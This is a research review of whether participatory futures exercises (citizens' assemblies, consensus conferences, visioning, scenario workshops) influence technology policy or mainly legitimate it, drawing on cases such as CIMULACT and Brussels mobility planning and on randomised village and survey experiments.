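# Do participatory futures exercises change technology policy?

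## What these exercises are and what counts as changing a decision

Participatory futures exercises are organised processes in which members of the public describe, compare or choose between possible futures to inform a decision. Governments, public agencies and companies have run them on nuclear power, genetically modified food, transport, research funding and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. The commissioning body, which orders an exercise and receives its results, is nearly always free to decide what to do with them. This freedom has led to a long argument between advocates, who hold that the exercises bring public wishes into decisions that experts and officials would otherwise take alone, and sceptics, who hold that they mostly make people readier to accept what officials have already decided.

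Suppose an agency asks a thousand people what they want from a technology and later publishes a plan that resembles their answers. Something close to this happened in the European Union, though it concerned research as a whole rather than a single technology. According to *CIMULACT*, the Danish Board of Technology's summary of the project it organised under that name, more than 1,000 citizens in 30 European countries met in the winter of 2015–2016 and described the futures they hoped for. Citizens, experts and other participants then turned these visions into 23 suggested topics for Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme. The European Commission acknowledged the project in the introduction to its next work programme, which covered 2018 to 2020 and some €30 billion. The University of Malta's *New directions for involving citizens in research and innovations agendas* (2018) reported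 that Lars Klüver, the project's coordinator, was happy that the Commission "has listened".

Hebáková, Ratinger and colleagues (2018), who belonged to the project themselves, compared the two lists in *Report on the impact of the project*. They found that 15 of the 23 citizen topics, or 65%, overlapped with topics in the work programme, but they read that figure much more narrowly than Klüver did. They wrote that the overlap indicates that citizens' wishes resemble the EU's research agenda, but gives no insight into whether the citizens contributed anything new or how far officials used the topics. Most of the topics fell under health, food security and European society, and officials would have known without a workshop that people want better health. Hebáková and colleagues therefore also questioned officials, who said that the project had affected the programme and that its results had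 also been used to justify parts of it. The overlap alone cannot distinguish between these two roles.

### The main formats

Several of the formats below are mini-publics, which are small groups chosen by lot or quota to resemble the population. Their members learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Participatory technology assessment means involving lay people in judging a technology's likely effects and the choices it raises.

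In citizen visioning, lay people write descriptions of a future they want, and others turn these into advice. In CIMULACT, each national group of about 36 people spent one day at small tables, where they started from their hopes and fears and wrote one vision per table. The advice went to the officials who plan EU research.

The Danish Board of Technology developed the consensus conference in 1987. In cases collected by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), these conferences averaged 16 participants and four days, according to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*. Participants question a panel of scientists, practitioners and policymakers, write recommendations that they must usually agree on unanimously, and present them to experts and politicians, with the press invited.

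A citizens' assembly is a much bigger undertaking. On average, according to Česnulaitytė, it involves 90 people and 18.8 days of meetings over about eleven months. Members hear from experts and affected groups, deliberate with trained facilitators and vote on a detailed report. The government then responds to the report. Ireland's well-known assembly of 2016–2018 made recommendations on abortion that led to a referendum.

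Scenario workshops bring citizens together with the people who would have to act. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes a two-day meeting of residents, policymakers, business representatives and experts. Participants criticise ready-made stories about life in the future, develop visions of their own and finish with an action plan that assigns responsibilities. The results go to local politicians and, in some projects, to a ministry.

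Foresight is structured work on possible long-term developments to inform present policy. Experts often do it alone, but in participatory foresight the public joins them, typically over several meetings, to produce scenarios, priorities or research topics for a ministry or planning office. Citizen visioning is often the first step, so the two labels overlap. In *Participatory foresight for technology assessment*, Sotoudeh and Gudowsky counted about 560 lay citizens and 610 experts and stakeholders in ten years of projects using one such method, CIVISTI, which CIMULACT drew on. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, credits an earlier exercise, Hawaii 2000, held in the 1970s, with embedding long-term thinking in policy "at least for a time".

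In an open written consultation, the commissioning body publishes a question or a draft, anyone may reply within a set period, usually some weeks, and officials summarise the replies. The OECD, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, ranks consultation below "engagement" because the government defines the issue beforehand in a consultation, whereas engagement gives citizens equal standing in setting the agenda. Organisers also combine formats. For the Forum Against Fakes, a German exercise on disinformation in 2024, 120 randomly selected people met as an assembly while online consultations gathered proposals and votes, and nearly 424,000 people took part in all.

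### Where an exercise meets a technology decision

A technology is usually shaped by a series of decisions, even if they look like one from outside. Somebody sets a research agenda, and a funder pays for part of it. A regulator or parliament permits or forbids a use. Engineers and planners settle the design, an authority writes rules for deployment, and some years later somebody reviews how it has gone. The OECD, in *Taking action to achieve meaningful citizen participation*, advises public institutions to decide whom to engage at which stage and to design the exercise accordingly.

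CIMULACT addressed the research agenda and, through the work programme, funding. In 2017 the South Korean government consulted the public on a question of permission, whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. It used a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they learn about and discuss an issue. Česnulaitytė recounts that 471 citizens met for three days and recommended resuming construction, and the government did so. The Danish scenario workshops of 1992 addressed design, specifically how energy, water and waste systems should work in an ecological housing area. Fourteen citizens at a 1999 consensus conference on gene technology in food asked for deployment rules, including an office to ensure labelling and a licence fee for companies selling modified food. Review has the fewest obvious examples. A standing panel would suit it,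 and Toronto had one for city planning from 2015 to 2017, with 28 residents who met for eleven full days.

The timing of an exercise affects both its chance of changing a decision and how easily an observer can tell whether it did. Early on, officials have more freedom to change course, but the advice tends to be general and passes through many people before a technology exists. Later, the question is more specific and an observer can see at once whether the government followed the answer, as in the Korean case, but the government may already have made up its mind. Andersen and Jæger require that some decisions still be open when a scenario workshop is held, and even then they name getting politicians to listen as the major challenge.

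### Uptake, influence and legitimation

A transport plan for Brussels can illustrate all four effects that need to be distinguished. In the autumn of 2017, 40 randomly selected residents spent four days in the regional parliament discussing what kind of neighbourhood they wanted to live in by 2030 and how they wanted to move around. They produced 74 ideas. The regional transport administration was drafting a ten-year mobility plan at the time, and *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) traces what happened to each idea in the plan.

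Uptake means that a recommendation appears in a later decision, for whatever reason. Vrydagh found a match in the first version of the plan for 48 of the 74 ideas, or 64.9%. This count includes partial matches. For example, the residents wanted the police to pay more attention to road safety, and the plan provided for a small bicycle police unit. Without partial matches, the count falls to 32 ideas, or 43.2%.

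Influence is the difference between the decision a body took and the one it would have taken without the exercise. Nobody can observe that second decision, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. Vrydagh started from what the politicians wanted before the panel met, as set out in the 2014 coalition agreement and the manifesto of the transport minister's party. Of the 74 ideas, 44 already fitted that agenda and none went against it. The plan fully incorporated 25 of those 44, but only seven of the 30 new ideas.

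Vrydagh then interviewed people who had handled the panel's results, and the policymakers among them could not remember learning any new idea from the panel. "Content-wise I have discovered nothing," one said. This weakens the case that the seven new ideas out of 74 show even a modest influence. The drafters were transport specialists who had probably met all of the ideas before, but the comparison had not included their prior views because administrators do not publish manifestos.

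Low uptake can also understate an exercise's influence. The Brussels panel proposed a road toll only for drivers from outside the city. A member of the minister's cabinet said this would have breached EU law, though Vrydagh concedes that officials can use legal arguments as a pretext for dropping ideas they dislike. The planners preferred a charge per kilometre for everyone. Under a strict count, this is a partial match at best, but the residents' idea may have helped to produce the charge. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020), a review of 131 studies of mini-publics, describes a case where the match overstated the influence. The recommendations of a deliberative poll on Canadian energy policy matched later policy well, but a closer study of the process found that bargaining among politicians and stakeholders had produced the policy and that the poll had very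 little influence.

Conceptual influence is a change in how decision-makers understand or frame an issue, when no decision can be traced to that change. The Scottish Government's *Public participation in policymaking* reproduces a framework from a network of climate-assembly researchers and practitioners that similarly distinguishes changes to policies and practice from changes to how people think. In Brussels, for example, several parties had been wary of a plan that restricted cars, and the panel gave them reason to think that most residents wanted reform. A cabinet member thought this had played a part, along with a wider shift in public opinion.

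If those parties would otherwise have blocked the plan, then the panel had influence in the full sense, even though it supplied no new content. Vrydagh leans toward this view, arguing that officials would hardly have dared to propose such a plan if the panel had backed the status quo. But this compares the real panel with one that reached the opposite verdict, and judging influence requires a comparison with no panel at all. The administration had main policy directions in mind before the residents met, and presented them to the panel. An exercise may well be able to stop a plan and still change nothing when it approves one.

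Legitimation means raising public acceptance of a decision without changing its content. One policymaker called the residents' resolution "a godsend" because it was so close to what the planners had already concluded. The planners could now tell opponents that ordinary people, as well as transport experts, wanted the change.

Legitimation, however, can mean two things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean an effect on public opinion, where residents accept the plan more readily because they know a panel supported it. Finding this out requires asking residents, preferably including some who never heard of the panel. The evidence for such effects is thin so far. Van der Does and Jacquet, in *Small-scale deliberation and mass democracy*, reviewed 60 studies of how mini-publics affect the wider public and, in the long run, their own members, and judged the evidence for most effects tentative.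 Legitimation can also mean a motive of the commissioning body, which orders or uses an exercise to win acceptance. Vrydagh's seven interviews bear on how officials used the panel, but not on whether the people of Brussels came to like the plan better.

The wish to legitimise a decision is a common motive for these exercises, and organisers often state it openly. The OECD lists the legitimacy and acceptability of decisions among the reasons to involve citizens, and FDSD's *Participatory Futures*, an introduction by supporters of the approach, lists legitimising policy as a benefit. This motive tends to be mixed with others. *Who is listening?*, a comparison of seven Dutch energy cases by de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, distinguishes substantive, normative and instrumental reasons for participation, which are roughly to improve the decision, to honour people's right to a say, and to get the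 decision accepted. A ministry that mainly wants legitimacy may still hear something that changes its mind, so evidence of that motive doesn't prove that an exercise had no influence.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Research has concentrated on the easier questions. Of the 131 studies that Jacquet and Van der Does reviewed, 105 examined whether decisions matched recommendations and 128 examined whether anyone in politics or the public sphere took notice. Only 16 examined lasting changes in how policy gets made. One of those concerned Canadian citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs into humans. The juries led to no clear, immediate change of policy, but interviews with people involved, held a decade later, showed that health officials had grown more favourable to public deliberation and had developed standard procedures for it, which an evaluation in the first year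 would have missed.

Jacquet and Van der Does recommend process tracing for the harder question of whether a recommendation caused a decision. The researcher lists each step by which the recommendation could have influenced the decision, then looks for the evidence each step should have left, such as a changed draft or a record of who raised the point in a meeting.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish in principle | What it leaves open |
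|---|---|---|
| Theory | How an exercise could influence a decision or merely legitimate it | Whether this happens, and how often |
| Randomised experiment | Influence, or an effect on public acceptance | Whether the result carries over to large national decisions |
| Count of adopted proposals | Uptake | Whether the proposals would have appeared anyway |
| Comparison with expert advice | Whether the public raised matters that experts had missed | Whether officials acted on them |
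| Case study | Influence or conceptual influence in one decision, if the records allow tracing | How typical the case is |
| Programme evaluation | Reported use, changes in thinking, and motives | Whether officials remember and report accurately |

Randomised experiments come closest to showing what would have been decided without the exercise, because they assign the exercise at random. But they need many similar decisions, such as those made by villages or local councils, and a government decides only once whether to finish a particular pair of reactors. For one-off decisions like that, the best substitute is a record of what officials intended before the exercise. Where no such record exists, Vrydagh suggests interviewing the officials before the exercise begins.

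## Theories of how public input shifts decisions or only legitimates them

Advocates and sceptics have each developed theories about what happens between a panel's advice and the decision. A theory of influence has to identify something an exercise gives officials that could lead them to decide differently, while a theory of legitimation has to explain why an agency would pay to consult the public when the answer won't change its plans.

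### What lay people might add

The reasons for participation can be substantive, normative or instrumental, and either side of a dispute can use the instrumental one. Stirling (2012) points out in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that a campaign group may use an exercise to give opposition a voice, much as a company may use one to win trust in a product. Theories of influence mostly start from the substantive reason, improving the decision, because only that reason requires that officials be able to change their minds.

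Lay people may know things that experts don't, as a case from Denver in the 1960s shows. *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes the case, which comes from Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods in American cities. Planners had assumed that residents badly needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions instead. This comes close to showing that the residents changed the decision, because the Model Cities technical director described what the planners had believed before they asked them.

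Lay people can also contribute values. Experts can calculate a risk if they know what might happen and how probable it is, but often they don't. Stirling calls this uncertainty when nobody has a firm basis for the probabilities, ambiguity when people disagree about which outcomes count as harm, and ignorance when nobody has yet thought of the outcome. Much of the dispute over genetically modified crops was about ambiguity. Some people worried about human health, others about farmers' livelihoods or who would own the seed, and a toxicologist has no special authority to rank these concerns.

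The case for consulting the public under ignorance seems weaker. Stirling points out that people outside formal risk assessment were the first to notice early warnings about ozone depletion, mad cow disease and chemicals that disrupt hormones. That is a good reason to listen to more people than the official assessors, but the outsiders were often scientists, such as the chemists who raised the alarm about ozone.

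Designers of citizen visioning have divided the work by assigning values to citizens and facts to experts. Sotoudeh and Gudowsky explain that in the CIVISTI method, citizens supply "target knowledge", a description of what life should be like in 40 or 50 years. Experts then supply knowledge of how things work now and how to reach the target. In a project on ageing in Vienna, citizens imagined new ways for several generations to live together, but their ideas became less ambitious as soon as they discussed the cost to the city. The facilitators suggested that financial help might exist in 40 years and steered them back to the vision. Experts later identified social isolation as the underlying worry and proposed, among other measures, meeting places to complement assistive technology.

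This keeps the visions imaginative, but it also means citizens never weigh the costs, and the people who do can drop whatever looks expensive. *Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer, 2008) acknowledges that this approach rests on a normative belief that the best way to combine knowledge and values is to involve everyone who can contribute them.

If lay people supply something that experts lack, plans should change where officials did not know a fact or had misjudged what people care about. Officials should also be able to name what they learned, which the Brussels policymakers could not do.

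### Early input and late input

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that bears on when to ask the public. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote it from his book. While a technology is young, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". A panel held early therefore has little evidence about the choices still open, and by the time much more is known, firms and governments have already committed themselves to the technology.

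Collingridge's account of energy planning shows how earlier decisions narrow the public's choice. Planners forecast high growth in demand as a precaution and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more energy because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct. By the time anyone asks the public about the next power station, refusing it seems more expensive than building it, and saving energy hardly looks like an alternative.

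Advocates of citizen visioning answer the early half of the dilemma by arguing that people need not understand a technology to say what needs it should serve. This seems right, but officials who hear about those needs still don't know which of several immature technologies would meet them.

Collingridge's own remedies focused more on keeping decisions reversible than on consulting the public early. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He also wanted public debate to continue after a decision, even about technologies already in wide use. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to ensure that weaker parties have any influence on the outcome.

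If the timing argument is right, late exercises should rarely stop anything that is expensive to reverse, such as a half-built reactor, and should mostly affect conditions like labelling or monitoring. They could still change a good deal where reversal is cheap. Early exercises should have more influence, but it should be general, affecting research priorities more than particular rules.

### Influence that takes years

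Carol Weiss's work on how governments use social research gives advocates of public participation a reason to expect influence that can't be traced to a single decision, though it applies to citizens' panels only by analogy. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss (1987) observed that many decisions seem to "happen" without anyone formally taking them. Officials in different offices take small steps that each rule out some possibilities, and the steps look like a decision only in retrospect. These officials act on what they already know rather than looking for a report, so an idea affects them only once people in the field take it for granted. Weiss described several ways ideas reach that point, including through policymakers' staff, newspapers and interest groups. Legislators seemed more receptive to evidence from interest groups than from researchers, because they understood what an interest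 group wanted.

Direct use of research requires many conditions to be met. According to AcaWiki's summary of Weiss's 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, these include a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, clear findings that arrive while those people are still deliberating, and no conflict with strong political interests. If even good research gets used directly mainly when it suits powerful people, then an agency that adopts only a public panel's convenient proposals is treating the panel much as governments treat experts.

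The US National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes Weiss's warning that gradual diffusion can distort ideas so much that the process resembles "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment. The theory that public input influences policy slowly is also hard to refute, since an advocate can always reply that the influence hasn't surfaced yet. Good evidence for it would be a term or an option that first appeared in officials' documents after the exercise and has no more obvious source.

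The TAMI project, a 2004 European study of technology assessment, offers a finer scale for such effects by separating raising knowledge, forming attitudes and initiating action. Even before a decision is due, an evaluator can look for what officials have learned and how their attitudes have changed. Attitude changes need careful interpretation, though, because they include both an official coming to share the public's doubts and a member of the public losing those doubts. A body seeking legitimation would hope for the second change.

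### Participation without power

Arnstein contrasted the Denver story with what usually happened. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to the Model Cities administration and defined participation as a redistribution of power. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to engineer support or to correct the participants. Informing lets people hear, consultation lets them speak and placation lets them advise, but officials keep the right to decide. In partnership, citizens negotiate with officials. Under delegated power they hold most of the seats, and under citizen control they run the programme. Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies on technology mostly sit on the middle rungs.

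Arnstein called consultation a "window-dressing ritual" when officials offer nothing beyond it. Her examples show that this can happen even when officials don't ignore the answers. In New Haven, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against each part of a grant proposal they had no part in writing. One part was a health clinic, and an observer compared the vote to asking who favours motherhood. Elsewhere, repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possible option. A city that built every playground would have acted fully on the mothers' top request, even though they made it without knowing about the insurance option.

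Arnstein's ladder measures who holds the power to decide, which can differ from who influences the decision. Denver's planners changed their plan although they were only consulting, and a panel with a formal veto might endorse exactly what officials wanted. If Arnstein is right about the general tendency, officials should adopt unwelcome proposals more often on the higher rungs. On the placation rung, adoption should depend heavily on whether participants have good technical help and an organised community behind them.

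### Trust, framing and markets

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, was more concerned with the questions officials ask. Around 2000, British and European institutions that worried about public mistrust promised to stop lecturing a public they considered ignorant and to start a dialogue. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, Wynne (2006) argued that they kept attributing new shortcomings to the public, such as a lack of trust, of understanding that science is uncertain, or of appreciation for the benefits. They did not ask whether their own conduct had given people reason for mistrust.

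Wynne's example is the British government's ten-year framework for science, published in 2004. The government promised to move debate "upstream", before technologies were ready for use, because public scepticism might otherwise hold them back. Its forums would cover ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts. Wynne objected that this left out the purposes behind the technologies and possible alternatives, so the public could only accept or refuse what was proposed. Yet the field research he cites found that people seldom demand that innovation stop. They typically want institutions to admit that surprises will happen, plan for them, and answer for the interests and purposes that drive the innovation.

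He attributed all this to institutional habit rather than deliberate deception, so officials' sincerity is not evidence against his view. Better evidence against it would be an exercise that let the public question a technology's purpose and was followed by some change in how the institution itself behaves.

Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, distinguishes appraising a technology, in which people examine the options, from committing to one of them. Appraisal can close the choice down to a single recommendation or open it up to several. Stirling argues that decision-makers can use expert analysis to justify a choice as easily as they can use participation, so replacing a panel with a cost-benefit study would not prevent this.

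In his 2012 essay, Stirling criticises exercises that must end in agreement, because a unanimous verdict can present a political choice as the voice of the public, just as talk of "sound science" can present one as expert judgement. He would rather have participants map several ways forward and spell out the political implications of each. Weiss gives his view some support by noting that studies meant to supply the one best answer often go unused or become ammunition for one side. But a minister who receives four pathways can pick the one she already preferred and credit the public with it, whereas a single clear verdict is at least awkward to ignore. Evaluators can also count the uptake of a single verdict much more easily than that of several pathways, so Stirling's approach may score badly even where it works.

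Gregory and Thorpe (2010) give an economic explanation in *Producing the post-Fordist public*. British science policy promoted public participation and the commercial exploitation of science at the same time, and they think the two fit together. Participants in an engagement exercise do a kind of work by interpreting a technology, reacting to it and helping to give it meaning. They write that such exercises "prepare the product for the market and the market for the product".

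Unlike most sceptical accounts, Gregory and Thorpe's implies that the product may change. A company that drops a feature because participants disliked it has taken their advice and may also have improved its sales. A change in content is therefore evidence against their account only if it disadvantages the developer, for example by limiting what it may sell or to whom.

### Replies to the sceptical accounts

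Arnstein complained that the Model Cities law gave elected city councils the final veto over plans. A defender of representative government would call this proper, because voters can remove a councillor but not a randomly selected panellist, so a council that obeyed a panel would hand power to people who are not accountable to voters. On this view, a council's refusal to follow a panel's advice does not show that the consultation was a sham. Arnstein herself saw a weakness in hand-picked citizen members who had no constituency in the community. The defender's argument assumes that representatives have considered the advice and will defend their decision to voters, and it does not apply to companies, because they are not elected.

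Sceptics also tend to treat public acceptance as a suspicious result. In *Understanding Risk*, the US National Academies count it among the benefits of deliberation, which they say makes decisions more rational and more legitimate. People have to live with many decisions they would have made differently, and it is surely better if they do so because they had a fair hearing. Wynne would probably agree, since he regards public confidence in science as necessary for modern society. The dispute is over what earns that confidence. One way to judge whether a process has earned it is to ask whether participants would still accept the decision if they knew how much their advice could have changed it.

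A single exercise can also change one part of a decision and win acceptance for the rest. According to the National Research Council, evidence can matter even when officials cite it for a position they already hold, because opponents then find it harder to ignore and evidence gradually plays a larger part in the debate. A panel's report might have a similar effect, since a minister who quotes it in support of one policy gives opponents a reason to quote its other recommendations. It therefore makes more sense to check whether each recommendation changed the decision than to judge a whole exercise genuine or fake.

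### Predictions that separate the accounts

Four observations would help to tell influence from mere legitimation, though they differ in strength.

- Authorities adopt proposals that are costly or unwelcome to them. This is the strongest sign of influence, because a body that only wants acceptance can usually pick convenient proposals instead, as authorities often do. If it adopts a costly one just to keep the peace, the decision has still changed. An observer still has to rule out other pressures, such as an election or a lawsuit. A rejection is less informative, since the proposal may simply have been a bad one.
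- Drafts change after the exercise, in the places that participants addressed. Denver's planners swapped one programme for another. If an exercise only legitimates, the later draft should contain more references to the public and much the same policy. This test fails for early exercises, when no draft exists yet.
- The question allowed a "no". Anyone can check this before the participants meet, by reading the invitation and the briefing material. If the public may discuss only how to introduce a technology, the exercise is unlikely to influence whether to introduce it, though it may still affect the design. Wynne and Stirling would want the question to cover purposes and alternatives as well. An open question proves little on its own, because a government may ask one when it is confident of the answer.
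- The authority explains its refusals. A body that owes a panel consideration rather than obedience should state which proposals it rejected and why. But a body that cares only about appearances has a motive to explain itself too, so this is the weakest of the four signs unless outsiders can check the reasons. They can check a named law or a published cost estimate, but they can do little with a general assurance that officials listened.

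## Randomised experiments on participation, decisions and acceptance

Few experiments have randomised how people take part in real decisions, and most of those took place in villages choosing between projects like roads, wells and irrigation canals. Survey experiments are much easier to run. Respondents read an invented news story about a citizens' panel and say whether they would accept the government's decision.

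### Village votes and village meetings

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 Indonesian villages that were about to apply for money from a national development programme. Each village could propose two small projects, a "general" one from the whole village and one from its women. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose their projects by ballot and 32 to choose them at meetings. In both groups, each hamlet, a cluster of houses within the village, could nominate one project of each kind. The villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants. A typical meeting drew about 48 people, mostly officials, neighbourhood heads and representatives of village groups, while the ballots drew 807 voters on average, or 79% of those eligible.

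The ballots had almost no visible effect on the type of general project. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the general projects in the voting villages and 61% in the meeting villages, and water and sanitation made up 12% and 13%. But voting greatly improved villagers' opinions of the choice. It raised the share who said the project matched their wishes by 21 percentage points, the share who expected to benefit from it by 18 points, and overall satisfaction with the programme by 13 points. Villagers were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or food, though Olken could not check whether they did. Most of these differences remained after he adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet and whether it was the kind the respondent had wanted.

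Villagers formed these opinions before any project had been funded or built. A forum of representatives from several villages later funded only 12 of the 49 general proposals and 11 of the 49 women's proposals. A survey taken after that decision might have found much less satisfaction in the villages that got nothing.

This is good evidence that taking part can make people happier with much the same decision. Whether it also supports the sceptics depends on why the decision stayed the same. The meetings may already have been choosing what many people wanted. 64% of the men Olken surveyed preferred a road or bridge, close to the share that the meetings chose, although far fewer women preferred one. Leaders may also have found ways around the ballot. One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to steer the project to a hamlet whose support he needed in the next village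 election. When his village got a ballot instead, he persuaded another hamlet to vote for the same project by promising to lobby for a road there later. Because he had to bargain for the project, the ballot shifted some power, which a comparison of projects would not show. With only 49 villages, Olken's estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change in project types.

Ballots moved the women's projects toward poorer hamlets, which suggests that poorer women gained some power. But the types of project also moved closer to what village leaders preferred, though this result was only marginally significant. Olken suggests that better-off people may have dominated the nominations in poor hamlets. Poorer women could then vote for a project near their homes, but perhaps not for the kind they most wanted. He concludes that they would also need more say over the list of options.

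Only women voted on the women's project, and only women became more satisfied with it. Their gains were modest and some could be due to chance, but they fit the pattern for the general project, where both men and women voted and became more satisfied. This is some evidence against the hope that a panel of 100 people will win over a whole country. Nearly everyone outside the panel is in the same position as the men who saw others in their community get a say in the women's project when they had none.

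A larger experiment in Afghanistan gave a partly different result. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, randomised whether 250 villages chose projects by secret ballot or at a consultation meeting. Ballots reduced the influence of local elites over the type and location of projects. The meetings were much like an advisory exercise, because villagers could discuss the options but an elected council kept the final decision.

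In the first of two earlier versions of the study, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013) compared each village's projects with what its residents had said they wanted before the researchers assigned the methods. Ballots did not significantly change which projects villages proposed or selected, but they did change which project villages ranked first. In villages that held meetings, the top-ranked project was the male elite's favourite 37% of the time, and ballots lowered this by 14.5 percentage points. For influential women, who were mostly relatives of powerful men, the share fell by 11.3 points from 25%. In the second version, Beath and colleagues also reported that villages with ballots put their projects farther from the headman's house.

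Monitors who attended the meetings saw council members keep control. About half of the council members spoke, compared with one in eight male villagers and one in twenty female villagers present. Council members had more influence than other attendees in 98% of the meetings, and in 35% they determined the final choice entirely.

It is less clear that ordinary villagers gained what the elites lost. The top project was also 7.2 percentage points less likely to be the ordinary men's favourite after a ballot than after a meeting, though that difference could be due to chance. Electricity gained the most, accounting for 37.5% of top projects after ballots and 18.8% after meetings. Yet only about 6% of ordinary men had named it as their first choice beforehand. Votes from ordinary women, whose preferences Beath and colleagues had not surveyed, might explain the gap, or people may have changed their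 minds once they saw the list.

Satisfaction rose in Afghanistan too, but only by an average of 0.084 standard deviations across four questions about village leaders and the household's economic situation. These questions were broader than Olken's, so the two increases are not directly comparable. The published article reports no systematic evidence that projects chosen by ballot did more good on average.

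Beath and colleagues offer several reasons why ballots had more effect in Afghanistan than in Indonesia. The Afghan sample was five times as large. Afghan villages generally consist of a single settlement, so people disagree more about what to build than about where to build it. Indonesian leaders expected further rounds of funding and could promise the losers a later project, whereas Afghan villagers had no guarantee of a second grant.

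Neither experiment included villages whose leaders decided without consulting anyone. Both measured the effect of replacing a meeting with a vote of all adults. Such a vote transfers more power than most participatory futures exercises do. A ministry that commissions an advisory panel can still reject everything the panel recommends, so its decisions would probably change less.

### The influence of the discussion leader

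People who run a meeting can affect its conclusions even if they have no vote. In 2004, São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum on how to spend the oil revenue it expected. Citizens discussed the question in meetings around the country, and the organisers assigned discussion leaders to the meetings at random. This allowed Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, to separate the leaders' influence from differences between the communities. They found that, on many questions, the leader's identity accounted for more than a third of the variation in the meetings' conclusions.

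An agency that adopts a panel's recommendation may therefore be adopting one that the panel would not have made under a different facilitator. The agency can also influence the advice, even in good faith, by choosing who leads the discussion. A forum with many meetings and leaders has some protection that a single panel with one lead facilitator lacks, because the leaders' leanings may partly cancel out.

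Such effects do not always occur. After Tanzania discovered major natural gas reserves, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss in small groups how to use the revenue and to hear from well-known experts. Deliberation reinforced people's wish to spend the money quickly, but it also raised support for independent oversight, limits on government borrowing, and selling gas abroad rather than subsidising fuel at home. Information alone did not account for these changes, and the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or fellow participants had swayed people.

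Part of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. In Tanzania they measured participants' support for policies, whereas in São Tomé they measured what whole meetings concluded. A leader can influence a group's conclusion without changing many minds, for example by deciding when the group has agreed. Citizen visioning resembles the São Tomé forum in that each table produces a single vision. Neither experiment tested whether the government acted on what people said.

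### When governments follow or ignore a panel

Most people only hear about citizens' panels second-hand, and survey experiments reproduce this situation. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether they supported a universal basic income of €200 a week. Each respondent then read about an invented decision that went against their view. Some read that no citizens' assembly took part, and others that an assembly had recommended the decision. A third group read that an assembly had agreed with them but that parliament, or voters in a referendum, had overruled it.

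This is close to a direct test of legitimation, because every respondent faced an unwelcome decision and only the process differed. Respondents found the decision fairer and were more willing to accept it when an assembly had backed it. The effect came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, presumably the people a government would most like to persuade. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly. Compared with a decision by parliament, it raised perceived fairness by 1.47 points and acceptance by 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 10.

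Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, ran a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Some respondents read that a panel of 50 randomly selected citizens had advised the Flemish government on how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The panel recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither, depending on the version. Other respondents read that the government had decided without a panel. The table gives the change in each rating compared with having no panel.

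| Experiment | What happened to the panel's advice | Fairness of the process | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germann and colleagues, scale 0–10 | Followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Germann and colleagues, scale 0–10 | Overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Van Dijk and Lefevere, scale 1–7 | Followed in full | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Van Dijk and Lefevere, scale 1–7 | Ignored | −0.64 | −0.53 |

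Both experiments suggest that a panel raises acceptance when the government follows its advice, but their results differ when the government does not. Flemish respondents thought ignoring a panel was worse than never having asked one, and they trusted the government less, by about a quarter of a point. Irish respondents still considered the process slightly fairer with an overruled assembly than with none, and it made no significant difference whether politicians or voters had overruled it.

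Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In the Irish experiment, the overruled assembly had always agreed with the respondent, and people may take some comfort from learning that well-informed citizens shared their view. The Flemish panel's proposals were drawn at random, so they often had little to do with what the respondent wanted. Ireland had also held several well-known assemblies, and its governments had adopted some of their proposals and shelved others, so Irish respondents may have expected less. Such panels were rare in Flanders, and people there may have taken the invitation itself as a promise to listen.

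An American laboratory game is consistent with the Flemish result. According to Van Dijk and Lefevere, the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse had one person divide $20, always keeping $17 and giving the other player $3. Players who had been able to say something beforehand were less satisfied and thought the divider less fair than players who had not. But the divider was plainly acting out of self-interest. A government that rejects a transport proposal may have better reasons, and people may be more forgiving if they believe it does.

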